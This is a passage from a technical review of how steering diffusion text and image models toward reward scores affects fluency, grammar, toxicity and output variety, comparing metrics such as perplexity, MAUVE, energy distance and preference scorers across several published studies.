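| SSD-LM, four particles | Acceptability | 17.4 | 95.7 | 45/80/90 |
| SSD-LM, best-of-8 | GPT-2 | 11.2 | 80.3 | 41/74/86 |
| SSD-LM, best-of-8 | Trigram | 13.9 | 76.8 | 42/77/89 |
| SSD-LM, best-of-8 | Acceptability | 18.4 | 97.2 | 46/82/91 |

With the GPT-2 reward, SSD-LM beats GPT2-medium on perplexity but not on acceptability, and with the acceptability reward the reverse is true. Someone who looked at only one measure could conclude that a steered diffusion model was better than an autoregressive model, and would credit a different reward depending on the measure.

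The comparison between SSD-LM and GPT2-medium is weak. GPT2-medium is another model from the same family as GPT2-XL, which measured perplexity, and this probably lowers its score. SSD-LM also sampled from only the most likely words that together held 20% of the probability, while GPT2-medium's threshold was 95%. Sampling from fewer words lowers both perplexity and variety. Steered and unsteered SSD-LM used the same sampling settings, so comparing them avoids this problem.

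Each reward also improved the score that the other targeted, but by less than half as much as the other did. The GPT-2 reward raised acceptability from 68.3 to 80.0, which is 43% of the gain from steering by acceptability directly. The acceptability reward lowered perplexity from 23.2 to 17.4, which on a logarithmic scale is 39% of the reduction from steering by GPT-2. The two scores overlap because grammatical text tends to be more predictable.

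The main drawback was a loss of variety. Under the GPT-2 reward, the share of distinct word pairs fell from 83% to 73%, compared with 80% under the acceptability reward. GPT2-medium had a perplexity of 14.1 and 89% distinct pairs, so low perplexity doesn't require this loss. The trigram reward reached the same perplexity with 76% distinct pairs.

The reward is a more likely cause of the loss than the particle method's copying of particles. Best-of-8 copies nothing, yet with the GPT-2 reward it had almost the same perplexity and variety as the particle method. The sampler also returned only one particle from each run, so copies within a run couldn't appear together in the results.

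The acceptability reward, by contrast, seems to have improved the text without making it much less varied. Its results resemble those of unsteered SSD-LM with ten times as many steps, which had nearly the same variety and a slightly higher perplexity. More steps improve the text without favouring any particular score, so the resemblance is a good sign. The ceiling on the acceptability score may help explain why the text stayed varied, but so may the classifier's lack of a general preference for common phrases. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

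Perplexity and acceptability improved under every reward and only variety got worse, so none of these results proves over-optimisation in the strict sense. But Singhal and colleagues neither asked readers to rate the texts nor measured whether the texts stayed relevant to their prompts, so we can't tell from their results whether the texts became more worth reading.

### MDLM: a simple reward beats a better language model

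MDLM started from a much worse position, which left more room for improvement.

| Sampler | Reward | Perplexity | Acceptability | Dist-1/2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | None | 85.3 | 28.9 | 57/91/94 |
| Four particles | GPT-2 | 49.0 | 39.8 | 52/86/92 |
| Four particles | Trigram | 40.3 | 37.0 | 50/87/93 |
| Four particles | Acceptability | 73.6 | 69.8 | 59/88/91 |
| Best-of-4 | GPT-2 | 55.5 | 32.9 | 54/88/93 |
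| Best-of-4 | Trigram | 52.1 | 30.1 | 53/89/93 |
| Best-of-4 | Acceptability | 71.4 | 59.4 | 57/90/94 |
| Best-of-8 | GPT-2 | 46.9 | 37.2 | 53/87/92 |
| Best-of-8 | Trigram | 45.9 | 35.4 | 52/88/93 |
| Best-of-8 | Acceptability | 68.2 | 73.1 | 58/91/94 |

The two rewards overlap less here. Steering by the GPT-2 reward raised acceptability by only 27% as much as steering by acceptability did, and steering by acceptability reduced log-perplexity by 27% as much as the GPT-2 reward did. After steering by acceptability, MDLM scored about the same on grammar as unsteered SSD-LM (69.8 and 68.3), but its perplexity was still three times as high. Part of this difference probably comes from SSD-LM's narrow choice of words. The difference is also consistent with the limits of the classifier, which can rate a sentence as acceptable even when it has little to do with the one before.

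The most surprising result is that the trigram reward lowered GPT2-XL perplexity more than the GPT-2 reward did, to 40.3 instead of 49.0. (The paper's running text gives 37.2 for the trigram reward, but the full results table gives 40.3.) GPT-2 is a close relative of the judge, GPT2-XL, so one would expect it to be the better guide to the judge's scores. Singhal and colleagues don't explain the result, but it has at least two plausible causes.

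The first explanation is reward strength. Both rewards used λ = 10, but if trigram scores vary more from text to text, the same λ selects more strongly under the trigram reward. The second is the mismatched words in MDLM's early predictions. A wrong word disturbs all of GPT-2's later predictions but only the next two of a trigram model, so trigram scores may be steadier while the text is incomplete. Best-of-n uses no λ and scores only finished texts. Its results give both explanations some support, since the trigram reward's advantage shrinks to 3.4 points with four draws and 1.0 with eight.

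The tables only partly support the claim by Singhal and colleagues that Feynman-Kac steering of SSD-LM outperforms best-of-n with twice as many samples. Steering with four particles did better than best-of-8 on the GPT-2 reward (11.0 to 11.2) but worse on the other two rewards. Across both models, four-particle steering beat best-of-8 on the steering measure in two of six cases and best-of-4 in all six. For MDLM steered by acceptability, it scored higher on acceptability than best-of-4 but had slightly higher perplexity and fewer distinct word triples.

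### Checking one classifier with another

Perplexity and acceptability measure different qualities, so a disagreement between them needn't mean that the sampler has exploited a scorer's mistakes. Two classifiers for the same quality give a more direct check. The toxicity experiment provides one through its held-out classifier, a model trained on a multilingual mixture of data. These are some of the results:

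| Model and sampler | Toxic, steering classifier | Toxic, held-out classifier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM, unsteered | 0.3% | 1.9% | 85.3 |
| MDLM, 4 particles, 4 predicted endings | 23.0% | 29.0% | 81.0 |
| MDLM, 4 particles, 16 predicted endings | 37.0% | 40.2% | 83.0 |
| MDLM, 8 particles, 4 predicted endings | 53.4% | 48.3% | 74.3 |
| MDLM, 8 particles, 16 predicted endings | 64.7% | 51.7% | 82.9 |
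| SSD-LM, unsteered | 0.4% | 1.2% | 23.2 |
| SSD-LM, gradient guidance | 22.3% | 22.6% | 40.3 |
| SSD-LM, 8 particles | 25.0% | 29.7% | 23.9 |
| SSD-LM, 8 particles, retrained scorer | 39.0% | 38.0% | 26.9 |
| SSD-LM, 4 particles with gradients, retrained scorer | 55.6% | 56.3% | 36.0 |

In 14 of the 17 settings that Singhal and colleagues report, the held-out classifier labelled more texts toxic than the steering classifier did. The strongest MDLM setting is an exception, and its 13-point gap in the opposite direction looks like clear evidence that the sampler exploited the steering classifier. However, the held-out classifier evidently has a greater tendency to label texts toxic, since it labels more of them toxic even without steering. This makes the two classifiers' rates hard to compare directly, so the change in each rate under steering is more informative.

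With four particles, predicting 16 endings instead of 4 raised the toxic share by 14.0 points on the steering classifier and 11.2 points on the held-out one, so most of the gain carried over. With eight particles, much less of the gain carried over. The toxic share rose by 3.4 points on the held-out classifier, which could be due to chance with about 900 texts per setting. Stronger selection apparently brought gains that appeared only on the steering classifier, but the held-out score never fell.

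A high toxic share doesn't by itself produce a gap between the two classifiers. In the last SSD-LM setting, the toxic share was 55.6% on the steering classifier and 56.3% on the held-out one. This setting used a scorer that Singhal and colleagues had retrained on 52,000 partly noised texts to make it judge unfinished outputs more reliably. The retraining may have left fewer errors to exploit, but the cause is uncertain because the model and sampler also differ.

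Agreement between the classifiers didn't guarantee good text either. Both labelled nearly the same share of the gradient-guided text as toxic, but gradient guidance raised SSD-LM's perplexity from 23.2 to 40.3. Eight particles without gradients produced a slightly larger share of toxic text at a perplexity of 23.9. Gradient guidance also raised Dist-1, a measure of variety, from 46 to 53, so the damaged text would have looked like an improvement if variety were the only measure.

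### Limits on steering strength

One response to such side effects is to set a minimum quality and steer only as strongly as that minimum allows. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) did this for sentiment, topic and formality. The method changes the model's internal activity rather than selecting among candidates. It uses a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break that activity into thousands of separate features, then strengthens the ones linked to the desired attribute.

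Zhou and colleagues tried 20 strengths, generated 200 texts at each, and chose the strength that best controlled the attribute within two limits. Perplexity had to stay below 100, and a language model had to rate fluency at least half as high as without steering. These limits are lenient for MDLM, whose unsteered perplexity was 46.0 under the language model Qwen2-7B. When they steered equally at every step, the chosen settings had an average perplexity of 86.3. The strongest steering within a limit usually lies close to that limit, so a lenient limit largely determines the quality of the result.

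The timing of steering made a large difference to perplexity at nearly the same degree of control. In MDLM, topic features reach half their growth in the first 2% of denoising steps, and sentiment features in the first 23%. Zhou and colleagues concentrated steering on the steps where each attribute forms. On MDLM, the attribute classifiers' average confidence was then 89.1%, against 89.5% when all steps were steered equally, but perplexity was only 59.7. Judged fluency fell from 2.32 to 2.15 out of 5, compared with 2.06 under equal steering.

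Perplexity did not work as a limit on steering for LLaDA, the larger masked model, because strong steering made its text repetitive, which lowered the perplexity. In one set of single-attribute tests, perplexity improved from 7.1 to 5.1 while the judge's fluency score fell from 3.56 to 2.64. With several attributes at once, the same method reached a perplexity of 4.3 and a fluency score of 2.30. For the other three models, perplexity and the judge ranked results similarly, with absolute correlations between 0.77 and 0.88. For LLaDA there was almost no correlation, so Zhou and colleagues relied on the judge instead.

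The judge matched the consensus of human raters on a five-point fluency scale only 73% of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned middling texts. The fluency limit seems not to have held everywhere. For Dream, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, average fluency fell from 3.75 to between 1.34 and 1.69 when Zhou and colleagues steered several attributes through the autoencoder. These scores are less than half the unsteered level, although the perplexities stayed under 100.

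### Outside judges and reward hacking

An outside judge can also show whether a particular reward has been over-optimised. Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) used such a judge in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* to test a new form of gradient guidance for text. Their reward models are language models trained to score answers to users' requests.

The difficulty with gradients is that a masked position has no definite word yet. A sampler can give the reward model an average of all the possible words, but that average may resemble no real word, so the score becomes unreliable. Or it can draw one word at random and score that, but then it calculates the gradient for one word and applies it to a whole distribution. Tejaswi and colleagues mix the two:

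$$e = (1-w)\,e_{\text{average}} + w\,e_{\text{sampled}}, \qquad w = \frac{H(q)}{\log K}$$

Here e is the list of numbers that represents the word inside the reward model, H(q) is the entropy of the text model's prediction q for that position, and K is the number of words in the vocabulary. When the text model is nearly certain, w is close to 0 and the method uses mostly the average, which is then close to a real word. When the text model is undecided, w rises towards 1 and the sampled word gets more weight.

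The outside judge was LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter model that rates answers from 1 to 5 on relevance, correctness, clarity, completeness and safety. Tejaswi and colleagues increased the number of gradient updates at each denoising step from one to five, and report that the judge's score "collapses" beyond four. Their detailed results show a milder effect. The table averages these results over three reward models for each of the three sets of prompts.

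| Prompts | Reward after 1, 4 and 5 updates | Judge after 1, 4 and 5 updates |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 6.05, 6.66, 6.79 | 4.28, 4.30, 4.31 |
| JudgeBench | 4.31, 4.82, 4.61 | 3.96, 3.96, 3.96 |
| RM-Bench | 7.55, 8.05, 7.94 | 4.08, 4.12, 4.03 |

Between four and five updates, the judge's score fell on only one set of prompts, by 0.09 on a five-point scale. The reward fell there too, which doesn't fit over-optimisation. A simpler explanation is that five updates were too many for the search to work well. The closest thing to a warning sign of over-optimisation is on RewardBench 2, where the reward rose steadily while the judge's score barely moved.

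A clearer conflict with an outside judge appears in a study that used no reward at all. Tanaka, Akamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems*, tested a sampler that masks some finished words again and lets the model replace them, mostly words in which the model has little confidence. They started this revision after 10%, 50% or 90% of the steps, and measured perplexity under GPT-2 Large and the CoLA acceptability score. Qwen3-32B, a language model that didn't know which method had produced which text, compared each result with one from the same model without revision. These are the results for SEDD, a small text diffusion model:

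| Start of revision | Perplexity | Acceptability | Judge's preference over no revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 33.1 | 0.285 | |
| After 90% of steps | 32.7 | 0.285 | 51.5% |
| After 50% of steps | 27.5 | 0.335 | 62.0% |
| After 10% of steps | 12.2 | 0.336 | 53.3% |

The earliest start gives much better perplexity and no worse acceptability, but the judge preferred the start halfway through. The earliest start lowered word entropy by 15% and made the text more repetitive. Tanaka and colleagues found the same conflict in two other models. In iLLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, the earliest start raised acceptability from 0.460 to 0.563, compared with 0.487 for the halfway start, yet the judge's preference was 55.7%, compared with 61.8% for the halfway start. The earliest start also increased the share of repeated seven-token sequences by four percentage points. A repeated sentence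 can be grammatical, so checking acceptability as well as perplexity doesn't reliably catch repetition.

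## Loss of variety that scores for single outputs miss

Perplexity, acceptability, word entropy and a judge's rating all apply to one text at a time. Researchers average them over many outputs, and the average can be the same whether the outputs are all different or all copies of one text. Steering by such a score can therefore reduce variety even if the scorer makes no mistakes. A generator that always returns the best-scoring text has the best possible average. Franca and Tong point out that this is also true of human ratings, and of contests in which a judge compares each output with one from a fixed set of opponents.

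### Two scores, two outputs

Adding a second averaged score, such as word entropy alongside perplexity, gives little protection. Call a generator's pair of averages optimal if no other generator improves one average without worsening the other. Amin and colleagues prove that a generator with at most two different outputs can reach any optimal pair, whatever the two scores are. The proof assumes a finite number of possible outputs and has four steps:

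1. Plot every possible output as a point, with one score on each axis.
2. A generator's two averages are a weighted average of these points, and the weights are the outputs' probabilities. All such averages together fill the convex hull, the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the points.
3. A pair of averages inside the hull can't be optimal, because there is room to move in every direction, including one that improves both scores.
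4. Optimal pairs therefore lie on the boundary, which consists of straight edges. Each edge joins two outputs, and mixing those two in the right proportions reaches any point on it.

For example, suppose a model can write only four texts, with these invented scores:

| Text | Word entropy (higher is better) | Log-perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| B | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| C | 5.2 | 3.1 |
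| D | 5.4 | 3.4 |

A generator that writes all four texts equally often has an average word entropy of 5.3 and a perplexity of 19.6. One that writes only A and B, half the time each, produces half as many different texts, yet its average word entropy is the same and its perplexity score is better, at 14.9.

Adding more scores of this kind doesn't help much. With three averaged scores, the hull is a solid with flat faces, and each face can be divided into triangles, so three outputs are enough to reach any point on its surface.

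The proposition describes an extreme that the scores reward. Trained generators are usually far from it, but tuning a sampler for low perplexity at an acceptable word entropy rewards moving towards it.

### What word entropy and Dist-n compare

Word entropy catches loops within a text. Pynadath and colleagues also defend it as a stand-in for variety between outputs, arguing that the mix of words within a text approximates the mix the generator would produce at any one position over many runs. That is reasonable if every output is a fresh draw, but not if the outputs are copies. If a generator produces the same news article every time, the word entropy can still be 5.4 nats, which is typical of human text, although only one word ever appears at each position.

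Adding the pooled word entropy defined by Franca and Tong would expose this case. It treats all the outputs as one long text. It can't be lower than the average entropy of the single texts, and the two are equal only if every output uses the same words in the same proportions. Articles on different subjects never do, so nearly equal values are a warning sign of lost variety.

Dist-n detects copied outputs only when the researcher counts them together. A 50-word text with 44 distinct words has a Dist-1 of 88%, and 20 copies of it scored one by one also average 88%. Counted together, the 20 copies have 44 distinct words out of 1,000, or 4.4%.

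Neither Singhal and colleagues nor *SSD-LM* (2022), the paper whose test design they followed, states which outputs were counted together when calculating Dist-1. The published numbers suggest that both pooled the continuations of each prompt. In *SSD-LM*, Dist-1 is 89% for human text, with one continuation per prompt, and 66% for GPT2-medium, with five. In the later study, GPT2-medium has a Dist-1 of 54% with 20 continuations per prompt. If the researchers had scored each text alone, the number of continuations would hardly matter. If they had pooled all 5,000 texts in the larger experiment, GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have limited Dist-1 to about 20%.

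If this inference is right, the Dist values for steered text rule out wholesale copying among the answers to one prompt. They would still not detect a generator that gave every prompt the same 20 continuations, or one that expressed a single idea in different words. A fall in Dist-n is also ambiguous. When Wang and colleagues steered MDLM with a sampler that learns from its earlier runs, the share of distinct word pairs fell from 92% to 77%. Each text may have become more repetitive, or the texts may have become more like one another, and these problems need different remedies.

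### Comparing a collection of outputs with human text

Other measures compare a collection of outputs with a collection of human texts. A generator that repeats one article scores poorly on them because human texts differ from one another.

The best known takes its name from the paper that introduced it, *MAUVE* (2021). A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorts human and generated texts into groups of similar ones. Let P be the shares of human text in the groups and Q the shares of generated text. For each mixture R = wP + (1 − w)Q, with w between 0 and 1, MAUVE plots the point

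$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R)}\right)$$

where c is a scaling constant, usually 5. The score is the area under the resulting curve. It is 1 when the shares match exactly and close to 0 when the two collections hardly overlap.

MAUVE scores depend on the number of texts. Every generator that Franca and Tong tested scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024, and Duo dropped from fourth place to eighth as the sample grew. Scores from studies with different sample sizes are therefore not comparable.

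Energy distance needs no clusters. It describes each text by numerical features and compares distances between texts:

$$2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y| \;-\; \mathbb{E}|X-X'| \;-\; \mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$$

X and X′ are random human texts, and Y and Y′ are random generated ones. Suppose the only feature is the number of people a text names, and human texts name either none or two, equally often. A generator whose texts always name one person has the right average, but its distance is 2 × 1 − 1 − 0 = 1 because its texts don't differ from one another. A generator whose texts named none or two equally often would have a distance of 0. Franca and Tong use similar handcrafted features, which describe a text's entities and organisation.

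They also introduce the Jeffreys coding divergence, which is based on data compression. A compressor saves space by giving short codes to patterns it expects, so one tuned to the wrong kind of text needs more bits. They fit one compressor to 512 human texts and another to 512 generated texts, then test both on new texts of each kind. If ℓ_H and ℓ_G are the numbers of bits that the human-text and generated-text compressors need, the two parts are

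$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\ell_G(\text{human}) - \ell_H(\text{human})}{\text{bytes of human text}}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{\ell_H(\text{generated}) - \ell_G(\text{generated})}{\text{bytes of generated text}}$$

The divergence is their average, and lower is better throughout. A high coverage figure means that human text contains patterns the generator rarely produces. A high fidelity figure means that the generator produces patterns that are rare in human text. (This coverage is a different quantity from the one in Huang and colleagues' theory.)

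Reporting coverage and fidelity separately can reveal a loss of variety that the average would hide. Plaid, a diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters, has similar figures for both, at 0.085 bits per byte for coverage and 0.075 for fidelity. ELF-M, another diffusion model, has a better fidelity figure of 0.050 but a worse coverage figure of 0.181. Its texts look like human text but leave out more of what people write than Plaid's do.

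The compressor uses only the previous 20 bits, or two and a half characters, so it measures spelling and very short patterns. RDLM has the best divergence of any trained model on the news sentences of LM1B, even though its text is barely readable. The measure could also miss a generator that recycled a few hundred ordinary articles, since their letter patterns would resemble those of English in general.

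### How the rankings changed

Franca and Tong applied these measures to 1,024 outputs from each of 12 trained models (11 diffusion models and one autoregressive baseline). The table ranks the models from 1 (best) to 12. Nemotron is the language-model judge.

| Model | Perplexity | MAUVE | Energy distance | Jeffreys divergence | Nemotron | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoBit-M | 1 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
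| Plaid | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ELF-M | 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Autoregressive | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| LangFlow | 5 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| FMLM | 6 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| SDTT | 7 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| FLM | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| RePlaid | 9 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Duo | 10 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 10 |
| SEDD | 11 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| MDLM | 12 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 11 |

CoBit-M ranks first on perplexity but last or nearly last on the three measures that compare collections of texts. Its outputs resemble one another, with a self-BLEU (the average overlap in short word sequences between pairs of outputs) of 0.545, compared with 0.050 for human text. MDLM rises from last place on perplexity to the middle of the table or better on the same three measures. Its texts are less fluent, but as a collection they are closer to human writing than those of several models with much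 lower perplexity.

Taking more sampling steps made the conflict worse for two models, CoBit-M and ELF-B (a relative of ELF-M). Their perplexity fell below that of human text while their energy distance grew. CoBit-M's outputs became more like one another, and individual ELF-B outputs became more repetitive. Choosing the number of steps by perplexity would have led to a generator further from human text.

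The collection measures rank the leaders differently, partly because they represent texts differently. Franca and Tong tried four ways of measuring distance with five language models that turn texts into numbers. For any one language model, the four distances ranked the generators almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.97. Changing the language model moved ELF-M from second place to ninth. Agreement between two measures built on the same language model is therefore weak confirmation. The case against CoBit-M, FMLM and FLM is stronger because MAUVE, energy distance and the compressor represent texts in quite different ways.

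Human raters agreed more with the scores for single outputs than with the measures for whole collections. Calculated from the published ratings, the correlation with the human ranking is 0.67 for Nemotron and 0.66 for perplexity, but only 0.39 for MAUVE, 0.27 for the Jeffreys divergence and 0.22 for energy distance. These figures are rough because they cover only 12 models. They also aren't evidence against the collection measures, because the raters compared short excerpts from different sources and had no practical way to notice that a model's outputs were alike. The raters even ranked ELF-M and Plaid above genuine web text. Nemotron was given complete texts, but it also compared one output with another, and its ratings tended to rise as the generators' variety fell.

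### Judging outputs in groups

A judge can assess variety if it reads several outputs from the same generator together. In GroupEval, the method that Amin and colleagues propose, a language model reads eight, rates the quality of each, rejects unusable ones and sorts the rest by content. Paraphrases and texts that differ only in names count as the same kind. The diversity score is

$$10\cdot\frac{V}{n}\cdot\frac{-\sum_k p_k\log p_k}{\log n}$$

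where n is the group size, V is the number of usable texts and p_k is the share of them that belong to kind k. Eight different texts score 10, four of one kind and four of another score 3.3, and eight of the same kind score 0. A generator with only two outputs can therefore never score above 3.3.

Word entropy can mislead in both directions. When Amin and colleagues gave MDLM the sharper, lower-temperature sampler, the main judge's diversity score rose at each of four step counts (from 6.0 to 7.6 at 16 steps), even though word entropy fell by 0.44 to 0.62 nats. The score probably rose because more of the texts made enough sense to be about something. Across five judges, diversity scores rose in 16 of 20 comparisons.

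DiDi-Instruct, the model trained to need fewer steps, has the opposite problem. Its perplexity was much lower than MDLM's, and its word entropy was mostly above 5 nats, the level Amin and colleagues used to check for collapse. But its diversity score was lower than MDLM's in all eight comparisons, by 1.8 to 4.7 points. The widest gap was at 16 steps with the sharper sampler, where DiDi-Instruct scored 2.0 and MDLM scored 6.6.

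The size of these gaps is uncertain. Each figure comes from 40 outputs per model, and nobody has checked the judge's sorting against human readers. In a separate run at the same 16-step setting, the main judge gave DiDi-Instruct 4.2, while two other judges gave it 8.3 and 0.9. The judges agreed much more closely on quality than on variety.

Small groups of outputs also reveal only severe collapse. If a generator chooses evenly among 1,000 kinds of text, eight outputs will all be of different kinds about 97% of the time, so it scores almost the same as a generator with a million kinds. Counting exact copies in a larger sample is an easy supplement. A generator that chose evenly among 10,000 texts would produce about 52 identical pairs in 1,024 outputs.

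### When one good answer is enough

A user who asks one question and wants one good answer may not care whether the generator could have written others. That is reasonable when an answer is simply right or wrong, though answers to different questions must still differ. Amin and colleagues tested the larger diffusion models LLaDA and Dream on school mathematics and programming problems at various temperatures. At temperature zero, the models always choose the most likely word, so the same question gets the same answer. This setting was best for both models in mathematics and for Dream in programming, while moderate temperatures made little difference for LLaDA in programming.

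The reply fails when people use many outputs together. If a thousand people each ask for a name for a new bakery, one excellent name can serve only one of them. Loss of variety can also make users share the same mistake. If a tenth of a varied generator's answers contain a serious error, about a hundred of a thousand users get one. If the generator has collapsed to a single answer drawn from the same pool, there is a one in ten chance that all thousand do. The expected error rate is the same in both cases, so an averaged score doesn't distinguish them.

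Variety also matters to a single user who can try again. If each attempt at a problem is independent and succeeds 30% of the time, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. If the generator instead repeats the same answer to each problem, and that answer is right for 30% of problems, ten attempts still solve only 30% of them. Best-of-n also needs variety, because choosing among identical candidates is no better than generating one.

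Training a new model on steered outputs and then steering it again can make a small loss of variety grow. Suppose the new model learns the tilted distribution perfectly and is steered by the same reward at the same λ. Its distribution already contains one factor of exp(λr), so the result is the original model tilted at 2λ. After three rounds of steering at λ = 1, the ferry-timetable model from the first section behaves as it would at λ = 3. It writes "It is what it is" 68% of the time, even though each round used only the mild steering that at first improved its output.

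## Image generation: each scoring model pulls towards its own preferences

Image models can be steered by many different scores, and researchers have swapped one for another while keeping the model and sampler the same. Steering raises whichever score guides it. Its effect on the other scores depends on what the guiding score does not measure.

### What the image scores measure

| Score | What it computes | Reads the prompt? |
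|---|---|---|
| FID (Fréchet Inception distance) | How far a collection of generated pictures is from a collection of real ones; lower is better | No |
| Inception Score | How confidently a classifier recognises each picture, and how evenly the pictures cover its classes | No |
| CLIPScore | Similarity of picture and prompt according to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts | Yes |
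| Aesthetic score | Predicted human rating of a picture's looks, from 0 to 10, based on CLIP's analysis of the picture | No |
| ImageReward | Predicted human preference, learned from ratings and rankings for match to the prompt, looks and harmlessness | Yes |
| HPS (Human Preference Score) | Predicted human preference, learned from people's choices among pictures for the same prompt | Yes |
| PickScore | The same, learned from choices that users of an online image generator made between two pictures | Yes |
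| GenEval | Share of pictures in which an object detector finds the objects, numbers, colours and positions the prompt asks for | Yes |

FID and the Inception Score both use Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For FID, Inception turns each picture into a list of numbers. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of these lists for generated (G) and real (H) pictures, then

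$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_G-\mu_H\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_G+\Sigma_H-2(\Sigma_G\Sigma_H)^{1/2}\right)$$

FID can detect a loss of variety because its last term grows when the generated pictures vary less than the real ones. The Inception Score measures variety only across classes, so a generator that repeated one perfect picture per class could get the maximum score of 1,000. The remaining scores are computed for each picture separately.

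### Searching for a good starting noise

If a diffusion sampler adds no randomness after the start, the starting noise alone determines the finished picture. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore treat steering as a search for good starting noise. Their simplest method, random search, is best-of-n with up to 256 starting noises.

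The first test used SiT-XL, a model that generates ImageNet pictures of a requested class. Two image-analysis models, CLIP and DINO, scored how clearly each picture belonged to that class. As the number of candidates grew, the individual pictures improved but the collection became less varied. The Inception Score kept rising, but FID got worse beyond a certain point. Precision (the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones) also rose, while recall (the share of real pictures that the generated ones cover) fell.

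Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking, using "verifier" to mean a scorer. CLIP and DINO may have scored every picture correctly, although the name suggests that the search exploited a mistake. They scored one picture at a time, so they could not reward variety.

A score that rates a whole collection of images, such as FID, avoids this problem. In another experiment, the sampler built its collection in batches, each time adding the batch that brought FID closest to zero, and FID improved substantially. But FID was also the measure of success, so the result shows only that such a search is possible.

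Two local search methods are a more practical remedy. Zero-order search starts from one random noise sample, tries a few small changes, moves to the best and repeats. Search over paths partly denoises several pictures, adds some noise back, denoises them again in different ways and keeps the best. Both stay close to their random starting points, so separate runs tend to give different results. On ImageNet, both raised the Inception Score with less damage to FID. With larger steps, zero-order search lost this advantage, and FID began to worsen after about 1,000 runs of the network.

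### The score optimised and the scores measured

Ma and colleagues generated pictures from the 200 written prompts in the DrawBench test using FLUX.1-dev, a model with 12 billion parameters. For each prompt, they used random search to choose one picture from 96 candidates. As an outside judge, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash rated each picture from 0 to 100 on accuracy, originality, visual quality, consistency and emotional effect.

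One of the four scorers was an ensemble of the other three. It ranked the candidates by aesthetic score, CLIPScore and ImageReward, and chose the one with the best average rank. Ranks avoid the problem that the three scores have very different ranges.

| Score optimised | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
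| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Steering by the aesthetic score lowered CLIPScore, and steering by CLIPScore lowered the aesthetic score. The aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt as input and often gives high scores to highly stylised pictures that stray from it, whereas CLIPScore rewards a close match to the prompt even when the picture looks worse. ImageReward was trained on judgments of both appearance and match to the prompt, and steering by it lowered neither score. Steering by CLIPScore raised ImageReward by 41% as much as steering by ImageReward itself did, while steering by the aesthetic score raised it by only 3% as much.

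The losses were only 2% to 3%, and Gemini rated every steered version above the unsteered one, so its ratings don't show over-optimisation in these runs. Random search can choose only among pictures that FLUX already produces, which probably limited the losses. Fine-tuning on the same two rewards can do far more harm. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which this fine-tuning left a model producing only one high-scoring type of image.

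Gemini rated the ensemble highest, while the ensemble achieved 46% of the possible gain in aesthetic score, 55% in CLIPScore and 72% in ImageReward. In a related run with a growing number of candidates, about 70% of the improvement in Gemini's ratings came from originality and emotional effect. Accuracy also rose, from 89.4 to 93.8, but visual quality rose only from 93.0 to 93.6.

Here, both local search methods got lower Gemini ratings than random search with all four scorers, and with each single scorer they also raised its score less. They may therefore preserve variety on ImageNet partly by selecting less strongly, as a smaller n would. The FLUX tests didn't measure variety, so they can't test this explanation.

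The best scorer also depended on the task. On T2I-CompBench, which tests whether pictures show the colours, shapes, textures, positions and numbers of objects given in the prompt, ImageReward beat the ensemble in all six categories. The ensemble includes the aesthetic score, which lowered texture accuracy from 0.63 to 0.58 when used alone.

### Swapping the scorer on an autoregressive model

*Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) repeated the comparison on Infinity, a 2-billion-parameter model that builds a picture in 13 stages from coarse to fine. The beam search keeps several partial pictures at each stage, completes each in several ways, scores the results and continues from the best.

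The same conflict between scores appeared with Infinity, which isn't a diffusion model, so it probably comes from the scorers. With 390 candidates per prompt, steering by the aesthetic score raised it from 6.06 to 7.75 but lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.67. Steering by CLIPScore raised it to 0.86 and lowered the aesthetic score to 5.86. In the aesthetic-score runs, going from 54 to 390 candidates raised the aesthetic score from 6.94 to 7.75, while CLIPScore fell only from 0.69 to 0.67 and ImageReward stayed at 0.95.

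Riise and colleagues then used each scorer to choose the best of 195 pictures and measured accuracy on T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of the test. They added LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.

| Scorer | Colour | Shape | Texture | Position | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
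| Aesthetic | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| CLIPScore | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
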